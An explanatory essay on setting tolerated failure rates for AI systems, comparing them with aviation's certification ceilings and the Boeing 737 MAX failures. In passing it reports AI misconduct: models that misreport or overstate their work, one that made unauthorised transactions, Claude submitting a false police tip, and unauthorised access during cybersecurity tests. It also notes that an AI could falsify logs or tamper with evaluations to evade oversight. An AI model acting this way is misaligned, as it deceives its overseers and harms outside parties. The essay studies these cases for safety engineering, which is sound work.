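# Tolerated failure rates as a standard for the behaviour of AI systems

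## From never acting badly to acting badly rarely

A tolerated failure rate is a limit on how often a system may fail per unit of use. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and construction work to such limits, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether AI systems should have them too. The stricter alternative is a zero-harm standard, which requires that a system never take an action we would judge bad.

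In 2020, the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger stated the zero-harm standard in a set of definitions meant to clarify the field's vocabulary. Hubinger called an agent "impact aligned" with humans if it takes no actions that we would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. A separate term, intent alignment, covers what the agent would do if it pursued its apparent objective without ever making a mistake. Impact alignment therefore rules out harmful honest mistakes as well as harm from bad aims. Read literally, the definition excludes an assistant that deletes the wrong file once in ten million requests along with one that does so every hour. Hubinger was naming a goal and mapping the problems in its way, which didn't require a tolerated failure rate, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs one.

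No current system meets the standard of never acting badly. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model) covering Claude Mythos 5.1 reports one kind of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs Anthropic monitored. Under a zero-harm standard, that rate and a rate of 10% both count as failure, but comparing rates makes it possible to rank systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office settings. Both models fail the zero-harm standard, but a customer choosing between them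 still wants to know which one misbehaves less.

Deciding whether to release an agent also requires knowing how often it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, and counted how often each broke constraints such as checking a customer's identity or refunding the right amount. The newest models broke them markedly less often. The researchers suggest that an organisation set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a sandboxed pilot into production, but they warn that a good score alone does not justify deployment. They add that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful when people review its work but unacceptable when it runs on its own.

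Even pessimists about AI do not insist on certainty. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he is not asking for "an absolute certainty of an AI not killing everyone". He would accept a powerful system that did one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Other fields tolerate far less risk, but their limits are also above zero. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects these very small thresholds, including the annual failure probabilities in the American standard for structural design.

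### The five parts of a tolerated failure rate

Stated exactly, a tolerated failure rate consists of a kind of failure, an exposure unit, a reference distribution, a ceiling, and the confidence with which someone must show that the ceiling holds. Take an AI agent that handles office e-mail. Its developer might decide that the failure to count is a message sent to someone the user has not approved. The exposure unit could be one task, and the reference distribution the mix of tasks that staff set the agent in an ordinary month. The developer then picks a ceiling, say 1 in 10,000, and asks for tests that support it with 95% confidence. In symbols, with D for the reference distribution:

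P(failure on a task drawn from D) ≤ p*, with confidence at least c

where p* is 0.0001 and c is 0.95. A change to any part changes the requirement. If a typical task involves ten messages, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per task is about ten times stricter than 1 in 10,000 per message.

California's records of driverless-car tests show why the exposure unit matters. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) reanalysed 479 disengagements, occasions when a test car left autonomous mode, that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies ranked in a different order by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile. Pan and colleagues accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They treat that evidence as expired once the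 model, its prompts or its tools change.

The confidence requirement is easy to confuse with the ceiling. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in safety-critical software, separate how safe a system is from how sure we can be of that assessment. Their example for a critical system pairs a failure probability below one in a billion per hour with 95% confidence, which they explain as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. A new e-mail agent might fail on only one task in a million, but it does not meet the standard until somebody has evidence of this. Bloomfield and Rushby regard where to put the ceiling as a social and political matter that depends on who bears the risks and who gets the benefits.

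A ban on one class of outcomes, such as a rule that a model never help anyone make a nerve agent, still allows no failures within that class. Other standards compare a system with another agent. If a driverless car must crash less often than a human driver, for example, the permitted crash rate changes whenever the human rate does.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a system has probability p of failing in each use, the expected number of failures in n uses is n × p. This is the average number of failures over many repetitions of those n uses. If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 1,000, the expected number is 1.

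An expected number of 1 does not guarantee that a failure will happen. To find the chance of at least one, start from the chance of none. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, so that the result of one does not alter the odds for any other, all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the example, the chance of no failures in 1,000 uses is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The chance of two or more is 26%. The chance of at least one failure is only 9.5% after 100 uses, close to n × p, but exceeds 99% after 5,000. Popular AI systems are used billions of times, so some failure is practically certain even when p is tiny.

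This formula assumes that failures are independent, but the expected number of failures doesn't depend on that assumption. Suppose that all 1,000 uses are copies of one request, that the system always answers the same request in the same way, and that 1 request in 1,000 triggers the failure. Then either all 1,000 uses fail or none do. The expected number of failures is still 1, but the chance of seeing any drops from 63% to 0.1%. This is an extreme case of common-cause failure, in which several failures share one cause and so tend to occur together.

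Analysts who assume independence can also misread a trend. When Pan and colleagues used a model that treats disengagements as independent, Waymo's disengagements per mile in the Californian data seemed to be falling slightly. But the monthly counts varied more than that model allows, and after correcting for this, the researchers could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

The same caution applies to layers of protection. Three filters that each miss 1 bad action in 100 will together miss 1 in a million if their misses are independent, and 1 in 100 if all three miss the same ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) starts from the premise that any AI safety technique may fail under some conditions, and treats the overlap between different techniques' failure conditions as a central question for the field.

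Engineers often express small failure rates in "nines". A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. In general, a failure probability p corresponds to −log₁₀(p) nines, so each extra nine means a tenfold cut in failures. In *Nines of safety*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2021) proposed the scale as a general measure of risk and noted that the number of nines shrinks as more people are exposed to a risk or are exposed for longer. For example, three nines per use become roughly two over ten independent uses and one over a hundred. Tao advises aiming for as many nines as one can reasonably expect rather than demanding infinitely many, which is what a zero-harm standard would require.

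### Whether high-reliability engineering carries over to advanced AI

Numerical ceilings are part of high-reliability engineering, which is used to build things like spacecraft instruments and missile guidance systems. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has long urged AI safety researchers to adopt it. In 2021 he called their rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had ever made. A year later he imagined hundreds of pages of documentation setting out specific behaviours and "acceptable error tolerances" for each area of application. Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes both remarks in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* and explains why he thinks such documents would be a waste of time.

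Byrnes worked until 2021 as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe. He says the engineers start out knowing exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about, and what temperatures, loads and adversaries it will face. They have models that predict the whole device's performance from the tolerances of its components. They then design tests that produce a lot of data to compare with the models, rather than just a "pass", because a mismatch can expose a problem that nobody had thought of.

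Byrnes counters with the example of an artificial general intelligence (AGI, here an AI with the abilities of a highly capable human) that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed, and Amazon's later value came partly from inventing it. One could instead specify only what the AI must not do, and one commenter on the post observed that the law already does much of this for human founders. Byrnes answers that a capable AI that follows the letter of such a list will find the loopholes, while an AI that reliably followed its spirit would need only one item, "Don't do bad things." That item is the zero-harm standard again, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to build a system that reliably meets it.

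Byrnes still calls the engineers' practices "the bare minimum". The solar probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's corona, and he expects that AGIs will likewise have a first real opportunity to entrench their power, with no second try for anyone else. He says that the specification would presumably have to describe the AI's motivation more than its actions, and admits that he does not know how to write it.

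Current practice partly supports Achiam. Another commenter noted that much of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT consists of writing a huge specification of how the model should respond to requests, such as those for medical advice or a bioweapon. A third suggested aiming for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate for a single run of a language model in dealing with certain kinds of hacks. Byrnes was willing to believe that language models can reach that rate, but he replied that a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track might be 10% or 0% reliable in cold rain. A ceiling on the failure rate that holds for one mix of situations may not hold for another, and nobody can specify the mix for an AI that will do things nobody has yet thought of. This objection is much weaker for present uses, where developers can sample the situations that arise.

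One commenter with a background in large computer systems argued that a data centre will run many AIs, so if 99.9% of them behave well, the task becomes building a reliable system from unreliable parts. That would require the AIs to fail independently, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together. Another such commenter warned that after about three nines (99.9%), each further nine costs far more money and means giving up far more in features and development speed.

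*The gap between systems safety engineering and AI safety*, by a practitioner who works on autonomous systems, criticises both fellow safety engineers who assume that their methods transfer cleanly to AI and AI researchers who discard the whole discipline. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the system against its specification. Accidents have come from gaps in the safety requirements, as in the Boeing 737 crashes, after which investigators found that the design had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. This helps Byrnes's case, since it shows that specification is the hard part even in aviation. But safety engineers can still manage a component that nobody fully understands by surrounding it with simpler guards that check its behaviour as it runs. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*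 (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby complain that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", the opposite of what they think the problem requires.

Safety engineers also disagree about method. Nancy Leveson of MIT argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that the existing methods of safety engineering are insufficient and need replacing. She looks for the causes of accidents in the whole system of machines, managers and regulators. A 2026 essay with the same title applies this approach to loss of control over AI. It points out that an AI system, unlike other machinery, can act on the people and processes that oversee it, for example by falsifying logs or tampering with evaluations. The failure rate that a developer observes could then fall while the true rate stayed the same.

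## The aviation model: one in a billion per flight hour

The best-known tolerated failure rate comes from the certification of airliners. A US federal rule, section 25.1309, requires manufacturers to design an aircraft's systems so that the more harm a failure would do, the less likely it is. The rule states the limits in words, such as "extremely improbable" for a failure that would kill several people. The numbers are in *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B), an advisory circular that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in August 2024 to replace a version from 1988. The circular has no legal force, and a manufacturer may propose other ways to show that a design complies.

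The ceilings apply to "failure conditions". A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or on people, such as an unwanted movement of a control surface, whatever mix of broken parts, mistakes and weather led to it. The FAA sorts these conditions into severity classes, each with its own ceiling:

| Severity class | Effect | Permitted likelihood | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ |
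| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins; passengers in distress, possibly injured | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ |

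The standard sets no limit on how often failures with no effect on safety, such as a dead entertainment screen, may happen. The FAA also explains its probability terms by what happens over a fleet's working life. A probable condition will happen at least once to each aircraft of a type, an extremely remote one may happen a few times across all of them, and an extremely improbable one should never happen to any.

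The phrase "on the order of" gives manufacturers some leeway. Because data on component failures are rarely precise, the FAA may accept a calculated figure up to twice the ceiling for a major condition and up to three times the ceiling for a hazardous or catastrophic one. It does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions.

The circular has most of the five parts of a tolerated failure rate. The failure condition is what is counted, and the flight hour is the exposure unit. The reference distribution is all the flying that aircraft of the type will do. The FAA defines the average probability as the predicted number of occurrences over the whole operating life of those aircraft, divided by their total flight hours. The circular sets no confidence level, such as 95%. Instead, the FAA asks manufacturers to justify their data and assumptions, and to be more conservative where they cannot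 validate an important assumption.

Nobody flies a test aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers reach figures like 10⁻⁹ by multiplying larger probabilities. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures, the first of which can go unnoticed for more than one flight. If the hidden failure is present at most one-thousandth of the time, and the second occurs once in a million flight hours, the combination has a probability of at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent.

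### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, which the FAA recounts in an appendix to the circular. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that hazards from the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these. They concluded that such hazards should cause a severe accident on Concorde less than once in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

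For catastrophic failures, the Concorde standard capped only the total, at 10⁻⁷. It gave no figure for any single catastrophic condition. But to check a total, someone has to analyse every hazard and add up the results, and the regulators found this onerous and somewhat impractical. In the later British Civil Airworthiness Requirements they therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

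10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The accident rate and the one-tenth share are estimates, and the rest is convention. The regulators made a decision about acceptable risk when they chose the past accident rate as the benchmark for a new aircraft. They assumed a hundred conditions to save work, and those conditions need not be equally likely or equally easy to prevent. If an aircraft had a thousand such conditions, all exactly at the ceiling, system failures alone would cause a catastrophe once in a million hours, which was the rate of severe accidents from all causes in the 1960s.

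Rushby reaches the same number another way in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). He imagines a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, any one condition would occur an expected 0.01 times over the life of the fleet, so it is reasonable to expect that it will never happen. The expected total for all hundred conditions is 1.

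Rushby notes that manufacturers now build some aircraft types in the thousands and that airlines fly them more intensively and for longer. If 5,000 aircraft each fly the same hours as in the example, a single condition at the ceiling would be expected to occur about 0.5 times, and a hundred such conditions about 50 times in total. The ceiling has still not changed. The FAA, which first adopted the British approach in 1982, says that it has kept the values because airliners' safety record in service remains acceptable. That record reflects the whole certification method, of which the number is only one part.

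### What the number does not cover

For each catastrophic failure condition, the manufacturer must show both that its probability is below one in a billion per flight hour and that no single failure could cause it. The FAA tells designers to assume that any one component will fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability". A valve that would bring down the aircraft by sticking is therefore unacceptable even if it sticks only once in 100 billion hours. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced engineer would agree do not happen, but it forbids manufacturers to use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies.

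Multiple failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Suppose that each of two sensors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is below the ceiling of 1 in a billion. But if one faulty power supply could disable both, losing both counts as a single failure, and the design is unacceptable if that loss would be catastrophic. The FAA also lists leaking fluids, fires, and mistakes in design or maintenance as possible common causes.

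Manufacturers may not lower a risk figure by averaging it over the length of a flight. Suppose a fault matters only during landing and has a probability of 5 in a billion per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is 0.5 in a billion per hour, which would meet the limit of one in a billion. But the FAA has the manufacturer divide the per-flight figure by one hour, however long the flight lasts, so the result is 5 in a billion per hour and the design fails.

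The FAA exempts emergency lighting and certain evacuation equipment from the probability ceilings because evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out how probable each scenario is. It accepts requirements for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

The most important gap concerns design mistakes. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. It defines an error as a wrong action by crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures. Engineers can find design errors in simple equipment by testing everything it can do, but a complex system has too many possible states to test, and sometimes nobody can even list them.

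For such systems the FAA accepts development assurance, which means following a rigorous development process. Developers write down every requirement, check that the set is complete and correct, and verify that the design meets it. The more severe the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous the work has to be. Rushby describes how this applies to software under DO-178B, a standard that has since been updated. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet all 66 of the standard's objectives, which cover activities such as reviews, tests and tracing requirements into code. Software at the next three levels down must meet 65, 57 and 28 objectives respectively.

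The ceilings are failure rates, while the objectives all concern whether the software is correct, and developers meet more of them at the higher levels. Rushby thinks it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should amount to a lower failure rate. Still, the approach had a good record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error.

The FAA also considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to pilots' errors. If a warning is easy to recognise and the required response doesn't overload the crew, the manufacturer may assume that the crew responds correctly. The analysis excludes sabotage, because the FAA's definition of external events covers lightning and bird strikes but not intentional acts.

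The ceilings leave out so much that they cannot predict how often aircraft will crash, and the FAA says they are not accident-rate goals or expectations. They apply only to hazards it calls "statistically controllable". Even for these hazards, a calculation that meets the ceiling is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Each began with a false reading from one sensor, but the error in the safety analysis was not in the sensor's failure rate.

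The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was already high. Boeing countered this with a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so a falsely high reading from that sensor would make it push the nose down in normal flight. If the pilots corrected this with their trim switches, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later.

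Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in the normal range of flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists four assumptions from FAA guidance that Boeing used to reach this classification. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and override it by moving the controls in the ordinary way, that doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength, that pilots would immediately trim away any extra force on the control column, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

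Because the condition was classified as major, its limit was 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, ten thousand times higher than for a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures did not apply. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, led the investigation of the first crash. According to its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the classification also meant that Boeing did not have to do two kinds of detailed analysis. One starts from each component and works out what its failure would do, and the other starts from an accident and works back to its possible causes. KNKT believes the first would have exposed the dependence on a single sensor.

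Boeing's assumption about reaction times also came from FAA guidance. After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators and NASA staff. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traced the assumption to instructions for test pilots. The report explains that Boeing allowed one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move a little over one degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome. The panel found no studies to support the four seconds. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events that the pilots expected.

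Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond, but it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser, without the sensor fault that caused it. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off a stick shaker (a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall) and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots.

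Boeing also changed MCAS itself during development, raising the limit on each activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement after flight tests showed that the system needed more at low speed. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the maximum. Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and kept its classification. It also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, since the crew would restore the trim each time. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E of the MCAS software requirements, but the international panel found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C, the third set.

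The panel also criticised how Boeing calculated the risk of an unwanted activation in another part of the aircraft's range of flight. Boeing rated this failure as hazardous, which required a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. In its safety assessment, Boeing reached that figure by multiplying the probability of the system failure by 10⁻³, the probability that the aircraft would be flying in that part of its range. This meant the system itself needed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁴. In the panel's view, the 10⁻³ came from guidance for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this kind of calculation.

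The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft that crashed in Indonesia read about 20 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Another crew had flown the aircraft with the same fault the day before. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, but this crew took about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations of MCAS, to find the remedy, which was to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. The crew of the next flight never found it, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use the cut-out switches. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently did so four months later, but their aircraft was already out of trim, and they seem to have switched the motor back on shortly before impact. That crash killed 157 people.

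KNKT points out that the probability analysis left out human error even though Boeing was relying on the crew to contain the failure. In effect, Boeing assumed the crew would always respond correctly. Under that assumption, an unwanted activation was rated only as major, so looser requirements applied. A more precise estimate of how often sensors fail would not have corrected this mistake.

Arguably, the aviation model is sound and Boeing misapplied it. Had Boeing rated the condition catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor. The international panel found that Boeing departed from its own instructions for safe design by relying on pilots before trying to remove the hazard. But the ban applies only after somebody has judged how severe the failure would be, and the FAA itself calls that judgment "necessarily qualitative". According to KNKT,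 Boeing's assumptions about pilots were also standard across the industry.

Regulators responded by requiring a design change. In its *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the agency listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second. As Claims Journal reported in *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020), the FAA required MCAS to take data from two sensors before the aircraft could fly passengers again. After its investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) also blamed the regulator, citing "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" alongside Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency. In its 2024 circular, the FAA kept the same ceilings but asked manufacturers to document pilots' response times more clearly, as Congress had instructed.

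### Component failures and design errors

When a learned model such as a chatbot behaves badly, the failure is more like that of MCAS than that of the miscalibrated sensor. MCAS was working as designed when it responded to the false reading, and every copy on every MAX would have done the same. Parts that wear out fail at different times, so engineers can observe thousands of them, calculate a failure rate and install a spare. A learned model doesn't wear out, and if its training has left it with a tendency to delete files when an instruction is ambiguous, every copy has that tendency. In the FAA's terms this is an error in development, and aviation assigns no failure rate to such errors.

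Development assurance, aviation's alternative to a rate, is also hard to apply to a learned model. It depends on tracing each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it, but a learned model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training rather than by engineers. Rushby adds that aviation's standards work partly because the industry investigates every accident and changes slowly, with new generations of aircraft 10 or 20 years apart. AI developers often replace a model within months. Borrowing the figure of one in a billion, even per decision instead of per hour, would therefore mean taking the number without the practices that made it credible.

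The best reply is that design errors have frequencies too. Flawed software goes wrong only when it meets an input that triggers the flaw, and such inputs turn up at some rate. Given a reference distribution, the software has a definite probability of failure, even if it contains no moving parts and always answers the same input in the same way. Rushby describes a way to connect this probability to evidence of correctness. Call software perfect if it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Reviewers can then judge how likely it is that a given program is perfect. Since perfect software never fails,

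P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

For example, if reviewers put the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000, and a flawed version would fail once in 10,000 uses, the probability of failure is 1 in 10 million per use. More evidence of correctness lowers the estimated chance of a flaw, which would solve Rushby's puzzle about the objectives.

This formula helps little with a large learned model, because nobody thinks that current models are free of flaws. The first factor is practically 1, which leaves the failure rate that testing would have to measure anyway. The formula is more useful for a simple guard around the model, such as a short program that blocks any payment above a fixed limit. If the model attempts a forbidden payment once in 10,000 tasks, and the guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw, the probability of such a payment going through is at most 1 in 10 million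 per task. This assumes that a flaw in the guard would not make the model more likely to try. The figure also averages over the reviewers' uncertainty about whether the guard has a flaw. Most likely it works for every customer, but if it has a flaw, they all have the same flawed guard.

Developers can also measure some of a model's failures directly, by running it on tens of thousands of sample tasks and counting ordinary misbehaviour. This is enough to check a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, so the reply succeeds for failures that are fairly common and not very harmful. In aviation, however, the numbers matter most for the most harmful failures. The FAA asks for no calculation for minor conditions but usually wants a detailed one for catastrophic conditions. Engineers can supply it because they have failure rates for the components, but nobody has such rates for the parts of a learned model.

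Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is easier to apply to AI than its figure of one in a billion. A developer who adopted this rule would assume that the model will at some point do the worst thing its access allows, however rarely it misbehaves in tests, and would design the surrounding system so that this alone could not cause a catastrophe. A second copy of the model monitoring the first would count as a separate safeguard only if the developer could show that the two fail independently.

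## What a failure rate for an AI system has to specify

The flight hour suits aviation because one hour of airline flying is much like another. An AI agent may spend an hour on one long job or on hundreds of short ones, so the right unit of exposure is less obvious. The failure rate depends on this unit, what counts as a failure, who judges it and which situations are included. Changing these choices can change the rate greatly, sometimes a thousandfold, even when the system's behaviour stays the same.

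### Actions, tasks and hours

Suppose that an agent makes a harmful mistake in 0.1% of its actions, such as edits to a file or clicks on a web page, and that one mistake spoils the whole task. If a task takes 500 actions and the mistakes are independent, the share of tasks that go wrong is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 39%

The same agent could be described as 99.9% reliable per action or as spoiling about two tasks in five. Both figures would be correct if each task took about 500 actions, failures were independent, and any one failure spoiled the task. To spoil at most 1 task in 1,000, the agent would have to fail on no more than about 2 actions in a million.

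The rate per task also depends on how long the tasks are. At a failure rate of 0.1% per action, tasks of 50 actions go wrong about 5% of the time. If customers come to trust the agent and give it tasks ten times as long, its failure rate per task rises about eightfold, even though its rate per action has not changed.

An agent's failure rate per hour depends on its speed as well as its failure rate per action. An agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 actions and takes 100 actions an hour makes a mistake every ten hours on average. If faster chips double its speed, it makes one every five hours. Aviation's ceiling for a major failure, 10⁻⁵ per hour, would allow the slower version one mistake in 10 million actions and the faster version one in 20 million.

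The 39% figure also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly. If they come in bursts of five, because the agent misreads an instruction and then repeats the error, the same rate of 0.1% per action spoils only about 10% of tasks. Agents also notice some of their mistakes and undo them. A developer who cares about spoiled tasks therefore has to count them directly, because their number can't be worked out from the rate per action alone.

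### From flight hours to camera images

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai (2025) of NASA's Ames Research Center derives a failure-rate ceiling for a neural network from one of aviation's ceilings. The example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a closed area. A camera films the ground ahead, and the network looks for No Entry signs in each image. Because pilots are supposed to spot the signs themselves and the system is only a back-up, an earlier safety assessment rated its failure as minor, with a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The assessment allotted 4 in 10,000 per flight to signs that the network misses. After allowing for an average of two signs per flight, Pai uses a ceiling of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

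The network can be far less reliable than that on a single image. It examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. The system therefore overlooks a sign only when the network misses it in 7 or more images. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the chance of overlooking it is

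Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p at 10%, this comes to about 5 in 100,000, well under the ceiling. It reaches the ceiling when p is about 12.4%. Pai accordingly requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images.

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a network that fails to recognise a muddy sign in one frame will probably fail in the next. In the extreme case, the network recognises a sign in all 12 images or in none. A network that misses 10% of images then misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the ceiling.

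Pai replies that the formula is only for setting requirements. To verify them, engineers must test the system on realistic sequences of images and check the ceiling per taxi operation as well as the limit per image. This is a fair defence, but it means the 10% figure has little value by itself. A developer who tested separate images, found that the network missed 9% of them and stopped there would not know how often the system overlooks a sign.

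Pai also leaves out false alarms and says this makes the requirements too optimistic. A network that reported a No Entry sign in every image would never miss one but would be useless to the pilots.

### What counts as a failure

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its assignment was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description of the killer.

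Whether Claude's false tip to the police was a failure depends on the definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The model arguably committed no failure if that means breaking an explicit instruction, but it clearly did if that means giving false information to a public authority. Anthropic's view that Claude should not have submitted the tip is sensible, but a developer who wants a failure rate has to decide what counts as a failure before counting. Otherwise the total depends on which cases happen to strike reviewers as bad.

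Pan and colleagues define failure differently from how many customers would. They count a correct answer as a failure of reasoning if the agent reached it by an invalid argument, and they count it as a success when an agent notices that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the matter to a person. A customer who scored every unfinished task as a failure would get a different failure rate from the same records, and would favour agents that guess.

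### When the judge makes mistakes

Nobody can read millions of transcripts, so developers often have another AI model judge them. When failures are rare, the judge's mistakes can far outnumber them. Suppose a model misbehaves once in a million outputs, and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 1,000. In a million outputs, the judge will raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch at most one real failure, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. A developer who counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of 0.1%, which is a thousand times too high.

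The developer could try to correct for this. Let r be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Then

share of outputs flagged = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Anyone who knows s and f can solve this for r. But if the developer knows f only to within 10%, f could be anywhere between 0.0009 and 0.0011. That uncertainty of 0.0001 in either direction is a hundred times the one-in-a-million rate the developer is trying to find.

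The alternative is to review every flag more carefully, which in this example means about 1,000 reviews for each real failure. Careful review removes false alarms but misses failures that the judge never flagged, so the resulting count is a minimum.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of this kind for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access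 that included the fourth.

Human-written answer keys contain errors too. Rabanser and colleagues took their customer-service tasks from a test called τ-bench, but kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 tasks they kept. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because a faulty key marks some correct answers wrong and so makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

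### The mix of situations

For a network that always gives the same answer to the same input, Pai defines the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ w(x) × P(x), summed over all inputs x

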